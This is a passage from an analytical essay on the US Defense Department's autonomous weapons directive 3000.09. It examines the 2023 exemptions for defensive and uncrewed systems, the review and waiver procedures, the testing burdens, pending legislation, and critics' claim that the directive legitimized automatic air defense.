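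The exemption for crewed ships and bases applies only to "local defense" and only against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks." The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles includes neither condition. Scharre notes the omission but doesn't explain it. It was probably deliberate, because the flow chart mentions time-critical or saturation attacks in the question on crewed platforms and installations but not in the one on uncrewed vehicles. The drafters may have assumed that a remote operator always sees less and reacts later than a crew on the spot, so any attack on an uncrewed vehicle is urgent. They may also have wanted flexibility. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz said in 2026 that the text was written to adapt to new technology.

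The missing conditions matter for an armed ground robot. Suppose the robot carries supplies and a launcher that can fire automatically at equipment, while a soldier watches through its cameras and can stop it. If an enemy drone dives at the robot from 300 meters away at 50 meters per second, the soldier has six seconds before impact. Firing automatically at the drone is plainly defensive and would meet even the stricter conditions for a crewed vehicle.

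Then an enemy tank appears 3 kilometers away, driving toward the robot at 10 meters per second without shooting. It will take five minutes to arrive, so the soldier has ample time to decide. If the robot were a crewed truck, automatic fire would not be exempt, because the threat is not time-critical and the enemy may not have attempted an attack. For the robot, the department would only have to show that destroying the tank counts as defending the robot.

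Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense soon after the revision came out that much depended on the word "defending," because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defending the drone. He imagined Spot, a four-legged robot, carrying supplies and an autonomous cannon for self-defense. If Spot came near enemy tanks, it could fight them without anyone having sought senior approval, so long as it did not target humans.

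Kallenborn is right that the exemption sets no limit on distance or urgency, but "almost any weapon" overstates what it covers. The exemption depends on the intended use, and a robot that a commander sends to destroy tanks is not defending itself merely because the tanks would shoot back. An operator must also be able to stop the weapon. Cases in between are harder, such as when a commander sends an armed robot to patrol a road where tanks are likely to appear. The robot's task is to patrol and its weapon is for protection, but it will foreseeably destroy tanks.

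Kallenborn also noted that tanks usually have people inside and saw "a lot of vagueness" in the rule about targets. The text is clearer than he suggests, though not more protective. A tank counts as materiel even with soldiers inside, as a bomber does with its crew. Once the soldiers climb out, the robot is not allowed to select them as targets.

Because the weapon need not be on the vehicle it defends, automatic fire is, on paper, easier to justify when it protects an empty boat than when it protects a destroyer's crew of about 300. Suppose an uncrewed boat sails beside an Aegis destroyer, and a lone aircraft approaches from 100 kilometers away. As calculated earlier, the crew has about 300 seconds to decide whether to fire, so this is hard to call a time-critical or saturation attack. The exemption requires such an attack for automatic fire to protect the destroyer, but not to protect the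 boat.

Nobody has reported a commander using that argument, and a reviewing lawyer would probably reject it if the boat were only a pretext. The simplest fix would be to copy the words "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" into the newer exemption, which would still cover the diving drone.

### Clarification or change

On the day of the release, an unnamed official quoted by Garamone called the update "a clarification, not a major change," and Breaking Defense quoted Horowitz calling it "not a major policy change." Both descriptions fit most of the edits to the exemption list. The rule for weapons with several modes, the wording on targets and the flow chart mainly spell out what a careful reader might already have concluded from the 2012 text.

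It is debatable whether the 2023 wording on networked defense changed the policy. A Navy lawyer could have argued since 2012 that a destroyer protecting a carrier was providing "onboard defense," because the weapon was on board a crewed ship. That argument would have been harder to make for an unattended launcher on a hill. The revision did change the policy for uncrewed vessels, where no such argument was available, even if the change affects few weapons so far. An automatic defensive weapon on an uncrewed vessel needed two approvals from senior officials under the 2012 text and needs neither under the 2023 text.

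Horowitz told DefenseScoop that unclear parts of the original directive had contributed to "perceptions of confusion" about the policy, and that he wanted to "clean as much of that up as possible" (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Kahn writes that Human Rights Watch wrongly called the 2012 directive a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some leaders in the department wrongly treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to developing them. She considers the revision close to the original in substance and values it mainly for its clarity, but she does not discuss the new exemption for uncrewed vehicles.

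The confusion continued after the revision. In June 2026, a department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." If "in the loop" means that a person selects the targets, the statement is wrong about Patriot's automatic mode, which the directive has treated as autonomous since 2012. If it means only that a person is responsible for using the weapon, the statement is true, but the public learns little from it about what the weapon does on its own.

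Human Rights Watch noticed that the revision loosened the rules for weapons that target equipment, and conceded that the exception for local defense "may be legitimate," although it wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Its main objection was that the directive still allows autonomous weapons that target people, after a senior review that officials can waive. However, its review mistakenly calls the exempt defensive weapons "semi-autonomous," when the directive calls them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. This makes the exemption look milder than it is, because these weapons choose their own targets. The review also does not mention networked defense or the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, so its conclusion that the revision did not radically change the policy is weak on those two points.

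Other critics thought that the revision would speed up development by making the review easier to navigate. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers," who would now know what the review involved. Human Rights Watch also suggested that the new procedures might accelerate development, but it cited an email from Klare, so this is not independent support. The argument is plausible for weapons that have to go through the review, but most weapons that defend ships, bases or drones do not, so the longer list of exemptions matters more for them than a clearer procedure.

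## What an exempt weapon must still pass, and who checks

A weapon on the longer list of exemptions does not need the senior review, but nearly everything else in the directive still applies to it. Some accounts wrongly treat supervised weapons as if the directive did not cover them at all. For example, *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), an early news item in the journal *Industrial Robot*, places electronic attack systems, cyberspace systems and weapons such as Patriot outside the directive's "jurisdiction," Patriot because it still needs human supervision.

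The news item is right only about cyberspace systems, which the Department of Defense's 2012 directive leaves out of its scope, along with mines, unguided munitions and a few other things. The directive covers Patriot and jamming equipment but exempts certain uses of them from one requirement. An Army program office that believed the news item would see no reason to follow the directive's rules on testing, training or display design.

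### What the senior officials have to verify

Every weapon goes through testing, reviews and management oversight, and the senior review is "something more," according to the department's announcement of the 2023 revision, as reported by Garamone. The 2023 directive requires the three officials to verify seven points before formal development and seven before fielding, up from five and six in 2012. Most of these points repeat duties the service developing the weapon already has.

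| Subject | Duty for every covered weapon, exempt or not | What the senior officials verify |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The service designs the weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The design allows it and, before fielding, the service has demonstrated it |
| Time and place | The weapon keeps each engagement within the limits its commander and operator intend, or else stops or asks for input | The design does this |
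| Non-targets | The service minimizes unintended engagements | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets |
| Testing | The service tests hardware and software under realistic conditions | Plans exist before development, and the tests have assessed the weapon before fielding |
| Correcting bad behavior | For weapons with AI, tests confirm that the service can rapidly reprogram them | The service can reprogram the weapon, with or without AI, fast enough to correct it |
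| Law | The service ensures that lawyers review the weapon | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding, in coordination with the department's general counsel |
| Training | The service certifies that operators have trained to exercise judgment and follow the law of war | Adequate training exists, and operators and commanders use it |

The rows on non-targets and on correcting bad behavior show the clearest differences in substance. "Non-targets" include both civilians and friendly aircraft. A legal review may overlook friendly aircraft because the law of war does little to protect a military from its own weapons. A lawyer reviewing Patriot would have had no particular reason to raise the danger to a British Tornado. The developers of an exempt weapon must still minimize unintended engagements, including friendly fire, but they don't have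 to satisfy anyone outside their service that they have considered what other aircraft will be in the area.

The rule on reprogramming can leave out older designs, because an exempt weapon has to pass that test only if it incorporates AI. The directive does not define AI, so it is unclear whether the rules Patriot's computer uses to sort aircraft from missiles would count.

For the other subjects, the standard is about the same, but the exemption changes who applies it. This matters most for the requirement of "appropriate" human judgment, because that standard is so loose. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. If the directive required a fixed time for an operator to veto a shot, such as ten seconds, it would hardly matter who checked.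 Instead, the Army decides whether the few seconds that a C-RAM operator gets are appropriate. For a weapon outside the exemptions, three officials from outside the service would also have to agree.

So the exemption mainly removes an independent sign-off. The officials who would give it are independent only of the service, since they belong to the same department and may want the weapon just as much. There is also a reasonable case for not asking them to review every new version of Phalanx, which does a familiar job and mostly shoots at targets with nobody inside. If the review is a simple checklist of existing rules, as Horowitz describes it, skipping it gives up little safety, but requiring it would also take little time.

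Patriot's history suggests that an outside reviewer could catch gaps in operator training. Officials required to verify that operators understood the weapon's limits could have compared the course materials with the test results, and might have noticed before 2003 that the courses left out the software's known errors.

But they would have reviewed a weapon only twice, before development and before fielding. Many of the training problems that Hawley described in 2017 arise years after fielding, so those reviews would not have fixed them. The services had been required to certify their operators' training since 2012, so if Hawley is right, having the Army check its own compliance was not enough either.

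### Who decides that a weapon is exempt

The service that develops a weapon also decides, at least initially, whether it needs senior review. Under the directive, the military departments submit the weapons that require approval, so the three officials may never see a weapon that its own service considers exempt.

The 2023 revision created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which can advise on whether a weapon needs review. Its members come from the offices of the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the operational test office and the Joint Staff. The military departments have no seats, which makes the group fairly independent of the people who want a particular weapon. But it gives this advice only when the service or agency responsible for the weapon asks.

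This arrangement makes unnecessary submissions much easier to catch than wrongly claimed exemptions. If the Navy submits an exempt weapon, the working group can point this out, and the Navy loses a little time. But if the Army wrongly treats a weapon as exempt, it has no reason to ask the group, and nobody else has a routine duty to check. For example, an Army team developing a launcher to defend a city automatically might read "installations with personnel" broadly enough to include the city. The working group's lawyers would probably object, but the team can proceed without consulting them. The under secretary for policy has general oversight of autonomous weapons and could presumably intervene if the office heard about the launcher.

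Since 2023 the team has at least had to record why a weapon is exempt, which the 2012 text did not require. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's purchasing rules include this requirement. The record "should occur before formal development and again before fielding," however the service buys the weapon.

A written record makes a careless classification riskier for the person who signs it, and gives an inspector general something to examine. But the directive does not require anyone outside the service to approve the record, or the department to publish it. The rule also does not apply retroactively to the original Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and C-RAM. It will probably produce records only for new weapons and for upgrades large enough to go through both stages again.

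### What is public about past reviews

When the directive was new, the department did not expect to use the senior review soon. David Ochmanek, a Pentagon policy official, said that no current development program would create an autonomous weapon, according to *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones*. This was doubtful, because the directive's definition includes supervised systems, and American developers were already working on supervised systems to shoot down rocket-propelled grenades. Ochmanek was probably thinking only of weapons that nobody supervises.

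Human Rights Watch notes that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." The Congressional Research Service reported the same year that it knew of no weapon that had undergone the review, and CSIS found no change in 2022.

The spokesperson's wording allows several explanations. The services may have developed nothing outside the exemptions, classified doubtful weapons as exempt, or avoided designs that would have needed approval. An outsider cannot tell these explanations apart without the services' reasons for each classification, which nobody had to record before 2023. Reviews may have taken place since then. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the process or to which weapons.

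The department must send Congress a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, so Congress may learn more than the public does. The defense act for 2026 added legal reviews to the report. Exempt weapons also need a legal review, so the report could now cover some of them if the department counts weapons such as guns that shoot down mortar rounds as lethal autonomous weapons.

### Waivers

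The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. In 2012 a waiver could not cover the legal review, an exception that the 2023 clause does not include. The 2023 clause also drops the word "operational" from "urgent military operational need" and lets any one of four officials request the waiver. The 2012 clause named three officials joined by "and," which suggests they had to ask together.

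The missing exception probably matters less than it seems to. A waiver under the 2023 text covers only the senior officials' approval and the section that describes their review. The services' separate duty to have lawyers examine every weapon appears elsewhere in the directive and refers to other department policies, so the waiver doesn't remove it. On this reading, the deputy secretary can waive the officials' check that the legal review is finished, but not the legal review itself. In an emergency, waiving the check could come close to waiving the review, since nobody outside the service would have to confirm that the review came before the weapon's first use. Restoring the 2012 exception would make clear that the legal review can't be waived.

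A weapon with a waiver is therefore treated almost the same as an exempt one. Its service still has to test it, train its operators and obtain a legal review, but the three officials do not have to approve it. The main difference is that Congress hears about the waiver.

The law requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days after a waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI legislation, shows that Congress put this duty into title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. A copy of the code on the website CustomsMobile dates the provision to 18 December 2025. The law also covers waivers under "any successor directive," so the department cannot end the duty by replacing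 the current directive.

No similar law requires notice when a service decides that a weapon is exempt, which gives program offices a slight incentive to read the exemptions broadly. An office with a doubtful case can seek approval, seek a waiver that Congress will hear about within weeks, or write an internal memorandum explaining why the weapon qualifies as local defense. The memorandum is the least trouble, and it is easiest to justify for defensive weapons because so many of the exemption's terms are undefined.

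### The order to rewrite the directive

The department can change any of these rules by reissuing the directive, and in June 2026 the president told it to issue an update. His memorandum, NSPM-11, contains nothing specific about defensive weapons, supervised weapons or the senior review. It requires the update to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on military AI. Under that policy, agencies should speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but also make sure, through rigorous testing, that AI is reliable and controllable.

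An official who wanted faster approvals could cite the first instruction to extend the exemptions or shorten the tests. The second would support keeping both as they are. But the memorandum's definition of controllability is looser than the directive's test for supervised weapons. It counts a system as controllable if people can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed," and does not require that they be able to act before the damage becomes unacceptable. A gun that its crew could correct only after a bad engagement might meet the memorandum's standard but fail the directive's.

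The Department of War does not appear to have published an update to Directive 3000.09 by early December 2026. *DoW Issuances*, the department's official list of directives, still showed the directive's date as 25 January 2023 in mid-August, and no new version had appeared by late September. The 2023 wording on defensive weapons is therefore the latest public version.

The department could in principle issue a restricted version, but the secretary would still have to notify the defense committees. The same list includes directives that only readers with a department certificate can open, among them one from 2020 on defense against small drones.

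### Gallego's questions and the 2027 defense bills

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) tried to find out what the update would contain before it appeared. In a letter of 12 June, he asked Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. The question most relevant to Patriot's history was how the new directive will prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or AI systems that recommend targets, from causing friendly fire. Gallego also asked whether the department had studied adversaries' interest in provoking accidents, how it was weighing fast adoption against that danger, how it would protect civilians in host countries, and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm. Finally, he asked about safeguards if the revision "compresses" testing, which would affect exempt weapons as much as any others. About a week later, NOTUS reported that he had not had a reply.

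The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense act would write the 2023 directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill's first stated purpose is to establish a policy on "maximizing autonomy and artificial intelligence systems," so it does more than impose restrictions.

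Codifying the senior review would change little for defensive weapons if the statute also included the exemptions. It could make the vague terms harder to fix, because the department would no longer be entirely free to define "local" or "networked" as it saw fit. The draft's other requirements would matter more, assuming they also apply to exempt weapons. The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the department would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

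Near misses are especially useful for studying weapons that rarely fire. US Patriot units had only 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, too few to learn much about the software from. If the computer misidentified 20 friendly aircraft as hostile and the crew caught the mistake for every one that a battery shot down, investigators with a record of those cases would have about 20 times as many errors to study, including some from before anyone had died.

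Lawmakers and former officials disagree somewhat about how much to write into law. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully require by law that humans make decisions on the use of force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy on this technology may be out of date in six months. That is a good reason to leave technical test methods to the department, but a weaker argument against requiring records and accident reports, which would be worth having whatever software the weapon used.

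Committees in both chambers have reported bills, listed as S. 4784 in the Senate and H.R. 8800 in the House by Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation. The Senate bill had not reached the floor by mid-June, according to NOTUS. The House committee's version, also on Bill Sponsor, has sections on regional test centers and on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels," the kind of craft whose automatic defenses the 2023 revision exempted. The Senate provisions will bind the department only if the House agrees to them and the bill becomes law. The 2026 act did not become law until 18 December 2025, so the final text for 2027 may also come very late in the year.

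### Faster approvals and a smaller test office

Meanwhile the department has been trying to get defenses against drones to its forces sooner. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Brandi Vincent, 2 October 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force, who said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy." Hegseth reissued the guidance in November. The guidance is meant to reform the department's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding weapons that can take out drones, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

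Neither memo appears to concern Directive 3000.09, and the directive's testing requirements apply however the department buys a weapon. But a supervised gun that protects a base from a swarm of drones needs no senior review, so the ordinary approval process is where someone might stop a bad design. Speeding up that process does no harm if the department cuts paperwork and contract disputes, but if it cuts testing, no later senior review will make up for the loss.

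It takes many test flights to show that such a gun rarely misidentifies friendly drones. If a system identifies *n* friendly drones in a row without a mistake, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*, assuming the flights are independent and typical of real use. After 500 perfect flights, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. At that rate, a base with 50 friendly drone flights a day would see a wrong identification roughly every three days. To show that errors are rarer than the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, about one for every 20,500 flights, testers would need some 61,000 flights without a mistake. Nobody will fly that many, so the evidence has to come largely from simulation and from data that units collect after fielding, and someone has to judge whether either is realistic.

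Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check the services' testing independently. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for major programs and any others it oversees, and evaluates whether those weapons have met the standards. It does this for exempt weapons too, so those under its oversight still get a check from outside the service. A cheap counter-drone gun may fall below the threshold for a major program. The service can then approve its own test plan unless the department puts the gun under the office's oversight.

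The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports, although the Senate draft would give it more to do. The 2023 directive relies on the office more than the 2012 version did when a service changes a weapon already in use. The 2012 version required testing of every new operating state, meaning a new condition or setting the system can be in. Since 2023, this testing happens "as directed by" the office. The services still have a general duty to test changes, but with a third of its budget, the office would probably direct fewer tests.

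This affects Aegis and Patriot most, because they change mainly through upgrades. Upgrades can also introduce faults that tests of operating states are meant to find, such as the confusion over "ready" that led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

A smaller test office would also weaken the senior review, since the three officials depend on test results and the office has a seat on the working group that supports them. But the officials could refuse to approve a weapon until someone produced the evidence. For an exempt weapon, the service and its ordinary chain of approval would decide whether to wait for that evidence.

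## Whether the categories legitimized existing practice or constrained it

The service that wants an exempt weapon does most of the checking itself, and the exemption for local defense describes something the services had automated long before 2012. These facts invite a serious charge against the directive, which at its strongest is that the Pentagon let machines select targets for decades without openly deciding whether it should. It then wrote a category that fitted those machines and excused them from review, the one new check that mattered. On this view, the old weapons did not have to change, and the review caught no other weapons. The exemption also gave automatic target selection an official name that made it look normal. Other governments could copy the exemption, and the department widened it in 2023.

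### Who makes the charge

No critic discussed here makes the whole charge, but Gubrud comes closest. He wrote in 2012 that the policy "pre-authorized" supervised weapons for local defense, and summarized it as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." He called this a "thin blanket" because he expected the strongest arms-race pressures to come from machines confronting machines. He also predicted that the department would use the policy to "deflect questions about killer robots." But he did not object to the exemption for existing missile defenses as such, and he praised the decision to count supervised weapons as autonomous.

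The part of the charge about norms comes mainly from Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and her co-authors. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* that academic debate concentrates on law and ethics and so misses how the weapons may shape norms. According to the summary of their book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, autonomous features in systems such as air defenses have "already incrementally changed use-of-force norms."

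Bode and Tom Watts develop the argument in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behavior, and argue that decades of operating air defenses have made a smaller role for the operator seem appropriate. They blame how militaries use the weapons, not the directive's categories. They describe the norm as "implicitly understood rather than explicitly stated by policymakers," whereas the directive is an explicit statement by policymakers.

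In 2013 Human Rights Watch took a view of defensive weapons nearly opposite to the charge that the categories legitimized existing practice. Its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls the directive a "positive step" and "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons. It gives Phalanx, C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome as examples of automatic defenses, and notes that the lighter rules for supervised weapons parallel Human Rights Watch's own position. The organization's 2023 review was more critical but still conceded that the defensive exception might be legitimate.

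When Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, which worked on both reviews, announced the second, it said more sharply that the directive could "facilitate" the development of autonomous weapons instead of adequately controlling it. That complaint is about autonomous weapons in general. The full charge that the categories legitimized existing practice therefore combines Gubrud's reading of the text, Bode's theory of norms and the clinic's worry about new weapons.

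### Describing, permitting and justifying

Whether the categories legitimized existing practice depends largely on what "legitimize" means. A policy can describe a practice by naming it, permit it by removing a ban or a condition, or justify it by giving people a reason to think it acceptable. For example, a road authority describes traffic when it records that most cars travel at 60. It permits that speed when it raises the limit from 50 to 60, and justifies it if the new limit leads drivers to believe that 60 is safe.

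The directive's description of automatic air defense can expose the practice as well as excuse it. In documents from 2011 and 2017, the British defense ministry defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction." Phalanx cannot do this, so it is not autonomous under that definition, and the British government could state that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a House of Lords committee urged the government to bring its definition into line with those of other countries.

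The American definition puts Phalanx's automatic mode in the same broad class as the weapons that campaigners want to ban, so the British wording would have better suited a department that only wanted its air defenses to look harmless.

Crews had been using automatic air defense modes for decades before the 2012 directive, so the directive did not lift a ban on them. It created both the senior review and the exemption from that review, so Phalanx needed no approval from the three officials before or after Carter signed. Gubrud's term "pre-authorized" accurately describes the form of the text, but the authorization changed nothing for weapons already in service.

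By contrast, the 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels expanded what the directive permitted by removing a condition that had applied for ten years.

Whether the directive also justified the practice is harder to establish, because that depends on what people came to believe and why.

### A line drawn around accepted weapons

The directive's defenders more or less admit that the exemption was written to fit weapons already in service. Horowitz writes that automatic defenses for bases and ships "have existed for decades" and that the directive exempts them because existing reviews are enough to ensure their safety. Gregory Allen's 2022 CSIS commentary praises the policy for taking into account that missile defenses are already in "broadly accepted use by dozens of militaries."

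Still, the categories did not fit existing practice perfectly. If the Department of Defense had wanted only to protect that practice, it could have exempted every weapon fielded before 21 November 2012. It instead listed conditions, and some established uses, such as a Patriot battery defending a city in automatic mode, met them poorly. A new weapon can also qualify for the exemption, and an old one can lose it if a commander uses the weapon in a way the conditions don't cover.

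This supports the best reply to the charge, which is that the exemption marks where the restriction begins. People who write a rule against a new danger often start with the cases nobody objects to, ask what those cases have in common, and require special permission for everything else. An automatic gun that fires at soldiers falls outside the exemption, as do a drone that searches a province for tanks and a destroyer set to shoot down every aircraft leaving an enemy airfield.

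Falling outside the directive's categories means only that three officials must approve the weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defense act would categorically prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The directive contains no comparable prohibition for any weapon.

The reply also works only if the listed conditions capture why people accept the old weapons, and on this point the critics have a better argument than their usual one. Human Rights Watch accepted defenses that respond to "an incoming munition, such as a missile or rocket," and considered them automatic because they follow a set sequence in a structured environment.

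The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, reached a similar view in 2020. As *Meaning-less Human Control* reports, the campaign wrote that Iron Dome and Phalanx "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because the systems operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, people can override them, and they "target munitions rather than people."

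The exemption covers "materiel targets," which include crewed aircraft, so it can apply to Aegis and Patriot as well as to guns that shoot down mortar rounds. Misidentifying a mortar round usually wastes ammunition, but misidentifying an aircraft can kill its crew. Patriot did this in 2003 in the crowded sky over Iraq, which was hardly a structured environment. Putting both kinds of weapon in one category can lead people to accept the missile systems because they accept the guns.

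The drafters could have limited the exemption to incoming munitions. Automatic fire at aircraft would then have needed senior approval, at least for new systems. This limit would have weakened ships' defenses, since a crew might have had to wait to fire until an attacking aircraft had released its missile. It would not have saved the British Tornado, but it would have matched what Human Rights Watch and the campaign accepted.

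Human Rights Watch's position is not entirely consistent. It accepts Phalanx, but its definition of fully autonomous weapons includes those with a human supervisor whose oversight is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. Phalanx may have less than two seconds to engage a fast missile, so nobody can supervise that engagement as it happens. If Human Rights Watch is right to accept Phalanx, the reason must be what the gun shoots at and where, rather than human supervision.

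### What the old weapons had to change

On paper, the directive constrained existing weapons, contrary to the charge that they could carry on as before. Exempt weapons must still meet its general requirements for testing, training and display design. In 2012 the Department of Defense also required the services to run regression tests after any later change to a weapon, to check whether new software had damaged safety features that used to work. That rule covered every subsequent Aegis or Patriot upgrade.

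Critics complain that the directive was empty for weapons already in service. In practice this is probably close to true, and Horowitz nearly concedes it. He defends the directive against the charge that it burdens developers by stressing how little it adds, saying that it spells out criteria that "weapons developers should already be meeting." If so, a service that was already following the rules had nothing to change, which answers the charge about burden but strengthens the critics' complaint.

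If the directive repeats older rules on testing and legal review, those rules still constrained the existing defensive weapons. Horowitz relies on this point when he argues that existing reviews are sufficient for defensive systems. Patriot is a difficult case for his argument because the Army's ordinary process did not ensure that training courses covered the software's known errors.

The best-documented improvements to Patriot's procedures followed the shootdowns of two aircraft in 2003, years before the directive, and Hawley still found the training inadequate in 2017. This suggests that the shootdowns changed Patriot more than the directive did, but one expert's account is not enough to establish how much the directive achieved across all four systems.

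Defenders can answer that a weapon with a good record does not need to change. Horowitz writes that the Navy has used Phalanx "safely for decades," recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. He omits the 1991 incident in which *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at chaff from *Missouri*, but one such incident in more than forty years would still be a good record for a gun on so many ships. How good the record is depends on how often and for how long crews have used the automatic mode, which Horowitz does not report.

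The directive did add one new restriction on the older weapons by barring combatant commanders from using them outside the exempt purposes without approval. Commanders who refrain from such uses because of the rule leave no trace of doing so, so the public record would look the same if no commander had ever wanted those uses.

### How a practice comes to look acceptable

*Meaning-less Human Control* offers the most detailed evidence that air defense has changed what militaries expect of operators. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defense systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and traced how upgrades added automatic functions. Since nobody can measure "meaningful" control directly, they used as proxies how quickly a system responds and how many targets it can track or engage at once. They also drew on the Patriot and airliner shootdowns.

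Bode and Watts conclude that operators went from active control to passive supervision and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles." They place operators on a five-step scale, from a person deliberating about each target to a program attacking with no human involvement. At one middle step, the program needs a person's approval before it attacks, and at another, it gives the person a limited time to object. They argue that at machine speed the first can turn into the second, because an operator who has no time to consider a recommendation is approving it by default.

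This is good evidence that the operator's job shrank, but weaker evidence for a norm, since people can do something for years without thinking it proper. Crews may have accepted automatic fire against missiles as an unpleasant necessity without accepting it for other weapons. How outsiders talk about these systems is better evidence for a norm. The most striking example is the campaign's remark about Iron Dome and Phalanx, in which an organization founded to stop autonomous weapons accepted two automatic defenses.

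The directive can hardly have caused that acceptance. Two days before Carter signed it, Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, had put such weapons in a separate class of automatic defenses in *Losing Humanity*. Britain also treated Phalanx as a special case, though it defined autonomy very differently. Lord Astor, answering for the defense ministry in 2014, said that a person assesses every target in British operations and, with few exceptions, also acquires it. He gave Phalanx as an example of an exception but added that a person must still authorize it to fire. Americans, British officials and campaigners probably made similar exceptions because they were all looking at the same long-serving weapons. This fits the charge against the directive less well than it fits Bode's theory that practice shapes norms.

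Existing weapons have nevertheless helped officials resist stricter rules. Horowitz explains that the United States opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. This reasoning takes the weapons as fixed, and a critic can fairly reply that their failure to meet the standard might be a reason to change how forces use them. Horowitz has a point about unguided weapons, though. Nobody can supervise an artillery shell after it leaves the barrel, and a rule that condemned all artillery would be little use as a rule about autonomy.

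In his essay, he also finds human judgment in both Phalanx and an imagined uncrewed aircraft that hunts bombers. This comparison can make an offensive weapon seem acceptable because it resembles an accepted defensive one. But the directive's categories weaken the argument because they exempt Phalanx and not the aircraft, a distinction that is lost when one considers only human judgment.

Critics are partly right that the directive serves as a model for others. Horowitz himself calls it a "role model" for countries writing their own policies. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reports that international NGOs embraced the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, and that the draft articles the United States and five other countries submitted at the UN in March 2023 contain the 2023 definition. Just Security notes that the directive's definitions also figured in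 a domestic dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

These examples show the spread of the definition, which includes supervised defenses, but they do not show any government adopting the American list of exemptions. Most governments have not come to support the wider policy either. In 2023, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. The United States opposed such a treaty.

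Automatic air defense itself spread mostly through purchases. A navy that buys Phalanx gets an automatic mode with the gun, whatever its view of Directive 3000.09. *Meaning-less Human Control* cites figures showing that manufacturers had produced more than 850 Phalanx systems for over 20 states by 2017, and that 89 states operated some kind of automated air defense.

There is little evidence that the directive legitimized automatic air defense, which people had already accepted for other reasons. The directive may have made that acceptance easier to cite, and may have broadened it somewhat by grouping missile batteries with guns. To show such an effect, critics would need to find a change in how officials or diplomats argued after 2012, such as governments citing the American category when they dropped their doubts about systems like Patriot. None of the critics offers such a case.

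### Whether the exemptions keep growing

Critics who expect exemptions to expand can point to the 2023 additions. The department widened the exemption in small steps, first from defending one's own ship to defending a ship alongside it, and then from crewed vessels to uncrewed ones.

The argument that the categories only drew a line around accepted weapons can explain the inclusion of networked defense, because warships had long protected one another, but not the exemption for uncrewed vessels, which were still too experimental in 2023 to count as established practice. The department exempted a kind of weapon before anyone had experience of how such weapons behave. This is the strongest support in either text for the charge that the categories loosen over time.

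The arguments for the exemption are that the weapon may fire only at equipment, an operator must be able to stop it, and it has no crew on board to endanger if it fails. But none of these conditions replaces the safeguard that Scharre and Horowitz stressed in 2015, which was having people close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

Some of the general wording also became softer. Human Rights Watch points out that the 2012 text called for measures to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the 2023 text asks for "sufficient confidence," a phrase that appears six times. The 2023 text also replaced "shall" with "will." A Pentagon official told civil society groups that this change only followed the department's style guide, which does forbid "shall."

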